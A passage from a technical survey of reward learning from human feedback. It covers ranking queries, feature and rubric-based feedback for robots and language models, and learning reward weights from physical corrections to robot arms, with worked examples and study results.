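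But the labeler also has to sort the drives. In the worst case, even a labeler with perfect judgment needs five comparisons to sort four items, at least ten for six and at least 19 for nine. The labeler makes these comparisons mentally and may have to watch some drives again. In the interface that Myers and colleagues built, all six videos appeared together and participants clicked on them from best to worst, which matches the repeated choices in the Plackett-Luce model. One button undid a choice, and another restarted all the videos. Showing the videos side by side shortens the viewing time, but the labeler can't watch all six closely at once.

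Published timings allow only a rough estimate of when ranking saves time over pairwise comparison. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) had five people compare pairs of short videos of simulated robot hands, and each answer took about 10 to 20 seconds. At that speed, the ten comparisons needed to sort six videos would take 100 to 200 seconds, so ranking all six at once would save time only if it took less than that.

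Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that people took more than two and a half times as long to rank four words as to pick one, which suggests caution about using rankings. Videos take longer to view than words, which favors rankings, but they are harder to remember, which makes sorting slower. Myers and colleagues themselves warn that long rankings may take too much time if the robot has to learn many reward functions.

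### Rankings that nobody sorted

In two recent robotics papers, software produces the rankings so that people don't have to sort trajectories. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) learned a reward for navigation from recordings made by mobile robots. Annotators answered five yes/no questions about the view from the robot's camera: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. They could keep their previous answers until something important changed, such as a pedestrian entering the scene.

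A formula then ranks many possible actions, each a combination of speed and turning rate. It uses the recorded action as a reference, or a safer one if the annotator reported danger, and scores the other actions by how close they are to this reference and whether they agree with the annotator's answers. The reward model trains on this ranking with the Plackett-Luce loss, the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability.

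The ranking therefore comes only partly from people. Their five yes/no answers carry at most five bits, whereas a ranking of 25 actions could carry up to 84. The rest of the order comes from the recorded action and the researchers' assumption that similar actions are almost equally good. Seneviratne and colleagues report a success rate at least 33.3% higher than that of other vision-based navigation methods on a real wheeled robot. They compared entire navigation systems, so the result doesn't show how much the rankings contributed.

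In the preprint *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (August 2026) replaced the human labeler with GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that processes images and text. They had it rank still images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They point out that a model can rank several images in one request and doesn't get tired, so the usual reason for preferring pairwise comparisons is weaker.

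Each method trained on four queries per round, 728 in total. A listwise query showed three, four or five images, and the researchers trained one reward model on the full rankings and another on the pairs from rank breaking. They also tested ordinary pairwise queries and RL-VLM-F, an earlier pairwise method in which the model analyzes the two images before choosing. The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts over five training runs:

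| Training signal | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings of three images | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Full rankings of four | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Full rankings of five | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Pairs from rankings of three | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Pairs from rankings of four | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Pairs from rankings of five | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Ordinary pairwise queries | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 | 39 | 28 |
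| True reward, for reference | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Full rankings and rank breaking didn't differ significantly for any task or ranking length. The largest gap, 26% versus 7% on Button Press, had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correcting for the number of tests. With only five runs and standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

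More surprisingly, the ranking methods didn't consistently do better than the ones that used ordinary pairs. A ranking of five images implies ten pairs, so the ranking methods received ten times as many pairs from the same number of requests. Yet on Drawer Open, the two pairwise methods did at least as well as every ranking method. The extra pairs may have been redundant, or the model may have made more mistakes with longer lists, but we can't tell which from the success rates.

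When Katkuri and colleagues reduced the budget to one ranking of three images per round, the success rate on Drawer Open fell from 74% to 49%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%. They summarize recent theory by Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that longer rankings can make learning more efficient if the items are informative enough. In Lee, Yi and Oh's experiments, rank breaking ran faster and performed better than the full Plackett-Luce model.

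### Rankings of language-model responses

Another advantage of choosing among several text responses to the same prompt is that the labeler has to read the prompt only once. For this reason, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four responses and asked for the best. They trained the reward model to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability of that choice. This probability is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula. In early trials they had asked for numerical scores, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently.

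About 5,000 choices were enough to train a model to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style. In the final evaluation, people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time, and training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. Summaries required 60,000 choices, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copied sentences as a quick way to verify accuracy, which suggests that reading the source carefully took too much effort.

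Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, where random answers would agree 25% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs of summaries, where chance agreement is 50%. Both results are a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so four-way choices don't look harder to make consistently than pairwise ones, although the texts and the people were different. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labelers much less often, 38% of the time for positive style and 46% for summaries.

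OpenAI moved from best-of-four choices to full rankings with InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired 40 contractors, who provided demonstrations and ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts. Rank breaking, which splits each ranking into pairs, gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, so the total was between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

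At first, the researchers shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training pairs well but predicted new ones poorly. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model was training on the same text up to eight times. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by processing all pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

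loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

The sum runs over all K(K−1)/2 pairs, and σ is the logistic function. The model then scores each response once and uses that score in every pair. For a ranking of nine, it processes nine responses instead of the 72 it would process if the 36 pairs were handled separately. Averaging also gives every prompt the same total weight. Without it, a ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four, although it can carry only about four times as much information.

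This procedure prevents the repeated training, but it still treats the pairs as separate judgments. Zhu and colleagues argue that the full Plackett-Luce likelihood would use the same rankings more efficiently. Their proof covers linear rewards, so the improvement might be smaller for a large neural network.

Several later projects collected judgments on only two responses at a time, including Meta's Llama 2, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) and the 2025 study in which annotators marked passages they liked or disliked. At that study's pace, an annotator would need about half an hour just to read nine long responses, before sorting any of them.

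## Questions about features

Even from a long ranking of trajectories, the learner has to infer which features produced the order. A feature question gets this information directly from the labeler. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu and colleagues had labelers compare two drives and then pick the one feature from the reward function, such as speed or distance to other cars, that was most responsible for their preference.

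### How a reason becomes evidence

The model assumes that labelers tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. A feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two drives in that feature:

P(labeler names feature f | ω) = exp(β_f ω_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β_f ω_i |ΔΦ_i|)

Here ΔΦ_f is Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B), the sum runs over all the features, and β_f sets how reliably the labeler names the right one. This is the noisily rational model again, with features as the options and contributions in place of rewards. A passenger who cares a great deal about speed will still rarely name it if both drives are about equally fast.

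To see what the answer adds, give the overtaking example a third feature, closeness to the center of the lane, with a value of 0.4 in drive A and 0.9 in drive B. One passenger cares mostly about the gap and has weights of 0.2 for speed, 0.7 for the gap and 0.1 for lane position. Another cares mostly about lane position and has weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Both value drive B 0.3 more than drive A, so with β = 5 both choose B 82% of the time, and the comparison can't tell them apart. With β_f = 5, their reasons differ:

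| Passenger cares most about | Names speed | Names the gap | Names lane position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap | 19% | 66% | 15% |
| Lane position | 19% | 15% | 66% |

If the learner starts with a probability of 50% for each passenger, the answer "the gap" raises the probability of the first to 82%. On average, the feature question provides 0.25 bits of information about which passenger is in the car, and the comparison provides none.

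If there are seven features and the labeler makes no mistakes, the feature the labeler names contributes at least as much as each of the other six. The learner therefore gets six inequalities about ω from the answer, whereas the comparison gives one.

Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once ω is fixed. A passenger can therefore choose drive B and name speed, even though speed counted in favor of A. They describe this independence as a design choice that lets someone get the comparison wrong and still name the right feature. As an alternative, they mention treating a feature as a plausible reason only if it favors the chosen drive.

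The formula also has a problem with negative weights. One of the seven driving features is closeness to the edge of the road, and a passenger who hates driving near the edge gives it a negative weight. Under the formula, this passenger is unlikely to name that feature, even when it determined the choice. To estimate β_f from real answers, Basu and colleagues used a version that avoids this problem by taking the absolute value of the contribution.

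### Tests in simulation and with students

The simulation used the seven driving features, 20 different sets of true weights and up to 40 queries. The algorithm used volume removal to pick each query from a pool of about 7,000, in which every drive was the best under some plausible reward function. When labelers never made mistakes, adding the feature question significantly raised the probability the learner assigned to the true weights. It also lowered regret, the reward lost in new situations by following the learned weights instead of the true ones. When labelers named features less reliably than the learner assumed, the results moved back toward those of comparisons alone.

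Ten students with at least a year of driving experience then answered 20 queries of each type and could skip the feature questions. Afterward, each student compared the best drives under their two learned reward functions in ten new situations. The students chose the drive based on the richer queries 74% of the time. They also rated these drives higher for matching what they wanted and for combining safety with efficiency.

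The study compared equal numbers of queries, not equal amounts of time, and it doesn't report how long the answers took. The follow-up question probably adds little time. Participants didn't seem to mind the question and rated its usefulness 5.8 out of 7 on average.

### Did the question make comparisons more reliable?

Basu and colleagues' pilot estimated β at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. At a reward difference of 0.5, labelers would then pick the better drive 94% of the time instead of 69%. If the learner only has to find out which of two drives is better by that amount, the comparison itself would yield 0.69 bits instead of 0.11, not counting any information from the named feature.

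But the two formats didn't use the same pairs of drives. The algorithm for the richer queries chose drives that differed in only a few features, because this makes the feature answer more useful. Such pairs are probably also easier to compare, since the labeler has fewer trade-offs to weigh. The choice model has no term for this difficulty, so easier comparisons show up as a higher β.

Basu and colleagues point out this explanation. They add that most users thought the feature questions had improved their comparisons (average agreement was 6.0 out of 7), but people can't easily judge whether their own comparisons improved. A cleaner test would show two groups the same pairs and ask only one group to give reasons.

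The uncertainty also affects the simulations of labelers who make mistakes. For these, the researchers followed the pilot and gave each format its own β for the comparison, so the results don't isolate the value of the feature answer. The results with perfect labelers don't have this problem.

### When the labeler doesn't know

A labeler may know which drive is better without knowing why. Basu and colleagues modeled labelers as answering "I don't know" when all the features contribute about equally. With seven features, the simulated labeler skipped the question if the formula gave every feature a probability between about 8% and 21%. The learner then updated only on the comparison and didn't use the skip as evidence that the contributions were similar, although "about equal" answers to comparisons had proved informative.

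Allowing skips helped. After 40 queries, the learner gave a total probability of 0.8 to weights close to the true ones, compared with 0.6 when labelers had to answer every feature question. ("Close" means an alignment above 0.9.)

The researchers then built the same skipping rule into query selection, so that the algorithm could avoid questions the labeler would skip. The probability of close weights fell to 0.23, about as poor as with no feature questions, even though the learner now had a correct model of the labeler, which should have helped further.

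Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal works badly with this model of skipping. That is plausible, since adding a feature question doesn't stop volume removal from favoring identical drives, which make all 14 combined answers equally likely. But the researchers didn't repeat the test with information gain, and they used only one set of true weights, so the result may not hold more generally.

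### Asking a designer to set the weights

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) use "feature query" differently in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. They ask the system's designer to set the weights of one or a few features while the algorithm holds the others fixed.

The method addresses a weakness of designing rewards by trial and error. In the paper's example, Alice is building an agent that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward weights until the agent picks the right flight from a training list, a nonstop one for $7. Because the agent never wrongly picked an overnight flight during training, she forgets to penalize them, and the next time it buys a cheap overnight ticket.

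A feature query can reveal the missing preference by asking about deliberately flawed reward functions. For example, the algorithm can fix the weight for layovers at zero, so that Alice has to choose between flights she would normally never consider. The learner doesn't take her answer as the true weight, because the fixed weights around it may be wrong. It assumes that she is more likely to choose settings that lead to better behavior:

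P(designer sets weights w | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behavior that w produces)

In simulations with 20 features and 20 queries, the method worked well with just one adjustable weight per query. That weight had nine possible settings, so each answer could provide up to 3.17 bits of information. The method worked better when the algorithm chose which weight to make adjustable than when the weight was chosen at random. All the designers were simulated, so the study doesn't show how accurately people set weights this way.

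The labeler in Basu and colleagues' study has an easier job, because a passenger who says "the gap" doesn't have to put a number on it or know that the car uses numbers. Both methods, however, need a list of features that people understand.

### Can people name what decided?

The passenger may not know the real reason for a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot responses. On four trials each, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps. One praised a swapped response as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors and they had just rejected it.

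Wu also recounts an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People favored the pair on the far right by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. A feature question would have done badly here because no participant would have named the real cause.

These results suggest caution, but they don't show that answers to feature questions are generally wrong. Wu's participants saw only one response when they gave their reasons, while a passenger can answer with both drives on the screen. Some of the participants' justifications also drew on the response they had originally chosen, so the real reasons weren't always lost. Wu suggests asking people for their criteria before they choose, which reverses the order of Basu and colleagues' query.

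Asking about features may also change people's preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes preferences that people assemble on the spot from whatever features are salient, and that shift with the context. A list that contains "distance to other cars" makes distance salient. The list in the pilot may have made people more consistent by drawing their attention to the features on it, which could be another reason for the higher β.

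### Teaching a missing feature

The list of features can also be incomplete. Suppose a passenger prefers drive B because the car brakes gently, but braking isn't on the list. They may choose the gap between cars as the next best reason, and the learner will then raise the weight on that gap. Comparisons have the same problem, since the learner can only fit the choice with the features it has, but a feature question points it toward a specific wrong explanation. An answer such as "none of these" would at least warn the engineer that a feature may be missing.

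Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give the robot a way to notice that a feature is missing. When a person pushes the robot's arm, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the actual push was much larger, the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot expresses this as a rationality coefficient:

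β ∝ 1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest sufficient push‖²)

Here a low β means the robot's list of features doesn't explain what the person did, rather than that the person is unreliable. If β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

The person teaches a feature with feature traces, which are movements along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, they hold the arm above the laptop and then move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. In an example from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the work, they teach the robot to keep a cup upright by starting with the cup upside down and turning it upright. A neural network learns to give earlier points in each trace higher values than later ones. A trace of 31 points, the average in the later study, contains 465 ordered pairs,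 although these overlap as much as the pairs in a ranking do.

A trace shows the robot how to measure the feature, but not how much the person cares about it. The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, then estimates the weight from the original push.

In one study, 12 people with technical backgrounds each gave ten traces for each of three features. They had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which some found frustrating. The learned features were still much closer to those taught by experts than to random ones.

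Bobu and colleagues then tested whether a learned feature improves the reward. In three tasks where the robot lacked one feature, their method recovered the true reward more accurately than a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. This held even when novices taught the feature and experts gave the network's demonstrations. However, experts also supplied the pushes that set the weights in their method. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the advantage was less clear when novices taught them.

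Later work looks for easier ways to find or clarify features. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) learns features from what users do as they explore a robot's behaviors, without separate teaching sessions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) revises the list of features each time a user corrects the robot in words.

Other methods keep a list of possible features and identify those whose weights are still unclear from the person's feedback. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot name such a feature in plain language before asking for a demonstration. The paper's user study compares this with showing people the robot's current behavior and with giving them no guidance. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs the labeler's attention to the unclear features during comparisons.

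People can also show which feature matters by changing the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that a single correction to a robot's movement changes many features. They let the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object's new position can explain the edit.

### What people leave out

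If someone explains a choice by mentioning only one feature, a listener will assume that the other features mattered little. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use this inference to create additional training data. They swap the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and assume that the preference stays the same.

Suppose the passenger chooses drive B and mentions only the gap. The software can swap the two drives' speeds, their lane positions, or both, which gives three new pairs in which the drive with B's gap is still preferred. With six features and one mentioned, a single answer gives up to 31 new pairs.

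This assumption is much stronger than that of Basu and colleagues, who infer only that the named feature contributed most. Peng and colleagues infer that the other features contributed nothing to this choice. If that is wrong, some of the new pairs will have the wrong label. For example, a passenger with weights of 0.35 for speed, 0.4 for the gap and 0.25 for lane position might prefer drive B by 0.15, with the gap contributing most. If the drives swap lane positions, this passenger prefers A by 0.1, but the software still records a preference for B.

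Peng and colleagues also ask labelers to compare each feature separately, such as whether they prefer the color of mushroom A or mushroom B. They tested both ideas on choosing mushrooms with six features. With simulated labelers who made no mistakes, the combination learned accurate rewards from fewer pairs than ordinary comparisons did, especially when only one or three of the six features mattered. It also did better than ordinary comparisons on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from human-written descriptions.

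They then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Those who compared every feature took significantly longer and were more frustrated than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who compared every feature and also described the important ones showed no significant increase in time or frustration. This is hard to explain, since they had the most to do, though differences between such small groups may account for it. The rewards learned from this group's answers were still the most accurate.

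However, the researchers gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so participants knew exactly which features mattered and weren't expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can report reasons they know, but leaves open whether they know the reasons for their own preferences.

### Error labels for language models

Researchers training language models have asked people to judge separate aspects of a response. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked three kinds of errors in answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences; sentences with wrong or unverifiable facts; and answers with missing information.

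The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. They used these models to train another model to write answers, rewarding it for relevance after each part of a sentence, for accuracy after each sentence, and for completeness at the end. The total reward was a weighted sum, for which they chose weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

The same annotators also gave ordinary preferences for comparison. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, in which an annotator either marked the errors in one answer or compared all six pairs among four answers. Marking therefore took more time per answer.

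The model trained on error labels made fewer errors of each type than the one trained on preferences, but its advantage in overall quality was much smaller. In 200 comparisons, annotators preferred its answer 61 times (30.5%), preferred the other model's 49 times (24.5%) and saw no difference 90 times (45%). The difference between 61 and 49 could easily be due to chance.

The separate criteria were easier to judge and to learn than overall preference. Annotators agreed more often about individual types of error than about which answer was better. The reward model for completeness correctly predicted 70.9% of comparisons on that criterion, while the model for overall preference correctly predicted 57.2% of overall comparisons.

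### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, often with a weight for each. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A language model checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from the division, which keeps rewards comparable across prompts, this is the robots' weighted sum of features with yes/no features. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes. With one essential, one important and one optional criterion, a response that misses only the optional one scores 0.85, and a response that misses only the essential one scores 0.5.

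In a second version, the judging model reads the rubric and gives the whole response a score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the fixed weights. Gunjal and colleagues used it to compare different sources of rubrics on 1,000 medical conversations, which they had kept out of training:

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
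| Rubric written by a language model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a language model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The test uses rubrics written by physicians, which probably favors models trained with rubrics. But rubric training also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to ratings without a rubric. Human-written rubrics did no better than those a language model wrote using reference answers, so people may contribute mostly through the reference answers.

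A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than rubrics for individual prompts because it missed what each prompt required. Robots have the same problem when a feature they need is missing. A language model can write a new list of features for every text prompt, but a robot also needs a way to measure each new feature.

Researchers now also use rubrics where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining rubrics with these checks worked better than using either alone. For tasks that a program can't check, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) draws on experts' feedback.

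### Scoring criteria is not giving a reason

A labeler who scores responses on given criteria supplies different information from one who says which criterion decided the choice. Suppose response A is accurate but long-winded, and response B is concise but contains an error. Careful labelers will mark the same faults whether they would choose A or B. If the marks depend only on the responses, they provide the feature values Φ but no information about the labeler's weights ω.

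A labeler who chooses A and names accuracy as the reason shows that accuracy mattered more than brevity. The answer also implies that A is more accurate than B, but it doesn't show where B went wrong or whether A also contains errors.

Whether it is more useful to ask people about a feature's value or its weight depends on which one the learner lacks. A car's software can measure speed and distance, so asking passengers to score them would mostly waste their time, and the questions should be about how much each feature matters to them. With text, the features themselves are hard to measure, and a reward model needs many examples of factual errors before it can detect new ones.

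Someone still has to choose the weights. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the model's answers became 46% longer, more complete and less relevant. The annotators' error labels couldn't show which version people would want.

A learner can estimate the weights of the criteria if labelers score each criterion and also judge the whole response, as they did for the HelpSteer datasets. Many preference datasets collect only the overall judgment. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that instructions to annotators often don't specify the criteria, so the reward model has to learn them implicitly. Asking labelers which criterion decided their choice would give more direct evidence about the weights, if people can answer accurately.

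Someone who labels rubric criteria "essential" or "optional" supplies weights, much like the designer in Mindermann and colleagues' method. But that designer sees the behavior each choice of weights produces, because people find it hard to state the right weights in the abstract. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a language model assigned the labels and the researchers converted them to numbers. No labeler chose between responses that met different criteria.

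## Physical corrections

A correction is a change that the labeler makes to what the robot is doing, whereas in most kinds of feedback the labeler judges trajectories that the software has chosen. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table, and its owner thinks it is holding the mug too high. The owner can push the arm down without waiting to be asked. The learner can then compare the robot's planned trajectory with the lower one that the push points toward.

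### Corrections, disturbances and demonstrations

Engineers have usually treated a person's push on a robot arm as a disturbance that carries no information about the task. The most common method, impedance control, makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path, so it gives way when pushed and returns to the path when released. This is the right response to an accidental bump, but someone who wants the arm to carry a mug lower has to keep pushing until the task is over.

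In a demonstration, the person guides the arm through the whole movement, while a correction changes one part and leaves the rest to the robot. Corrections are therefore easier to give, but the corrected path may still be far from what the person wants.

Some robots learn from interventions by imitation, repeating what the person did without inferring why. In a simple version, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and follows the new path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, compared this with reward learning in a simulation where a person wanted the robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The robot that learned a reward avoided the laptop after four corrections. The robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more force, because each push changed the path only locally. A learned reward also carries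 over to other parts of a task, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to the next.

### From a push to new weights

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should learn its reward from a person's pushes while it is still carrying out the task. The 2021 article extends this work and gives the full derivation.

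The robot begins with an estimate of the weights ω and plans the best trajectory for them, ξ_plan. When the person pushes, the robot estimates the trajectory they intended:

ξ_push = ξ_plan + μA⁻¹U

Here U is the push at the moment it happens and zero at all other moments, and μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the change over neighboring points, so the estimated path bends smoothly between its fixed start and end instead of differing from the old path at only one point.

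A version of the noisily rational model then connects the bent path to the weights:

P(ξ_push | ω) ∝ exp(R(ξ_push) − λ‖ξ_push − ξ_plan‖²)

People tend to push toward trajectories with a higher reward, but pushing takes effort, and λ sets how heavily that effort counts against the reward. The model therefore treats the corrected path as better than the planned one, but not necessarily the best possible.

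An exact calculation would need a sum over every trajectory the person could have pushed toward, which takes too long while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues approximate the sum using only the region around the planned path. They also keep a single best estimate of ω instead of a full belief, and assume that ω is probably close to the previous estimate. The most probable new weights are then

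ω_new = ω_old + η[Φ(ξ_push) − Φ(ξ_plan)]

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a feature has a higher value on the bent path than on the planned one, its weight rises. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on ω. The robot replans with the new weights and continues.

Suppose the robot has two features, closeness to the table and distance from the person, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with weights of 0 and 0.5, so it keeps away from its owner and ignores height. The owner, who is sitting beside the arm, pushes the mug down and also pulls it a little closer. With η = 1, the update works as follows:

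| | Closeness to the table | Distance from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Path after the push | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Difference | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Old weights | 0 | 0.5 |
| New weights | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Under the new weights, the value of the bent path rises from 0.20 to 0.40, while the planned path stays at 0.30. The robot now looks for the best path under the new weights, which may not be exactly the bent path.

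### Coactive learning

The same update had already appeared in coactive learning, in which a person repeatedly makes small improvements to what a system proposes. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied it to robot arms. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, describe three ways to improve a trajectory. The user can tap a better one in a ranked list on a touch screen, move the arm by hand to fix one point of the path, or drag that point in a simulator.

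The method requires only that the improvement closes some fraction α of the gap to the best trajectory, on average. If the robot's proposal is worth 2 to the user and the best trajectory is worth 10, an α of 0.25 means that the improved trajectory is worth 4 on average. Jain and colleagues proved that after T rounds of feedback, the robot's average shortfall from the best trajectories has an upper bound proportional to 1/(α√T). The bound halves when the number of rounds quadruples, and it doubles when α halves. Improvements that fall short of α on average add an error that more rounds may not remove.

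They also tested a learner that treats each improved trajectory as the best possible one. On grocery-checkout tasks, they scored how well each method ranked trajectories that experts had rated, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Over 20 rounds of feedback, coactive learning averaged 0.89, while the learner that assumed perfect feedback averaged 0.45. That learner accumulated contradictory examples, because a trajectory that improved on one proposal could be worse than a later one.

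Five students then trained Baxter, a two-armed robot, on ten checkout tasks each, such as moving a carton of eggs or a knife. Each task took an average of 5.5 minutes and required about three choices from the ranked list and two corrections by hand. The students' average ratings of the trajectories they had taught ranged from 3.0 to 4.4 out of 5. They made more corrections by hand on the harder tasks, probably because the ranked list sometimes contained no good trajectory.

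In coactive learning, the robot uses the feedback for its next proposal, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues' robot changes the rest of its current movement.

### Does learning reduce the effort?

In the 2021 article's study, ten people with technical backgrounds worked with a seven-jointed robot arm. In the three tasks, the arm carried a cup tilted, too high above the table, or over a laptop. Participants corrected the arm both when it learned from their pushes and when it used impedance control without learning. The researchers showed them the desired path beforehand and asked them to make the arm follow it with as little interaction as possible.

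With the learning robot, participants used significantly less force and spent significantly less time pushing during the 15-second movements. The cup also stayed closer to the desired path. On seven-point scales, where higher is better, the average ratings were:

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Required little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
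| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

These are large differences for a study of ten people, but the comparison favored the learning robot. The other robot always returned to a wrong path, so it needed constant pushing, and the learning robot had only one unknown weight to find in each task. The researchers also chose the goals, so the study doesn't show how well people convey their own preferences. The learning robot was no more predictable than the other, and one participant said that a hard push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

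### Unintended learning

In the mug example, the owner wanted only to lower the mug. But the push also brought it closer to the owner, so the update reduced the weight on distance from 0.5 to 0.3. The robot will now pass closer to its owner for the rest of the task, and the owner has to push it away again. This unintended learning is common with robot arms because a person can hardly move one joint without changing the position or angle of the robot's hand.

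Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, proposed updating only one weight after each push. They assume that the person is trying to change only one feature at any moment, though which one can vary during the movement. Ideally, the robot would calculate how changing each weight would alter its best path, and find the weight whose effect most resembles the push. This is too slow during a movement, so the robot updates the weight of whichever feature the push changed the most. The features therefore need comparable scales.

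In the example, closeness to the table changed by 0.4 and distance from the person by 0.2, so only the weight on closeness to the table changes. The new weights are 0.4 for closeness to the table and 0.5 for distance from the person. The bent path is now worth 0.48 and the planned path 0.42, so the robot has still learned to carry the mug lower, and it gives distance from the person the same weight as before.

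A simulated person who tended to pull the cup toward their body had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two methods did equally well.

Twelve people then tried both methods on the real arm. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features needed correcting, updating one weight at a time led to significantly more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, the cup's angle came out better with this method, but its height came out worse. One possible reason is that pushes meant to lower the cup sometimes tilted it more than they lowered it, so the robot would update the wrong weight and ignore the intended change.

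In both tasks, the one-weight method made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported having to undo fewer mistakes. However, it didn't significantly reduce the force they used or the time they spent pushing. The researchers told participants which method the robot was using, and this could have influenced their ratings.

### Pushes that belong together

Updating one feature at a time still treats each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk et al., 2021) gives an example of how this can fail. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag toward a wet part of the table. A person wants the bag somewhere else, without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm toward the right place deforms the bag, and pushing the other restores its shape. If the robot interprets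 the pushes separately, it learns from the first that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. The score D adds up the rewards of the paths that result from each push, gives earlier paths less weight, and subtracts a penalty for the total effort. They then compare it with the highest score that any sequence of the same number of pushes could have achieved:

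P(sequence | ω) ≈ exp(D(sequence, ω)) / exp(highest possible D under ω)

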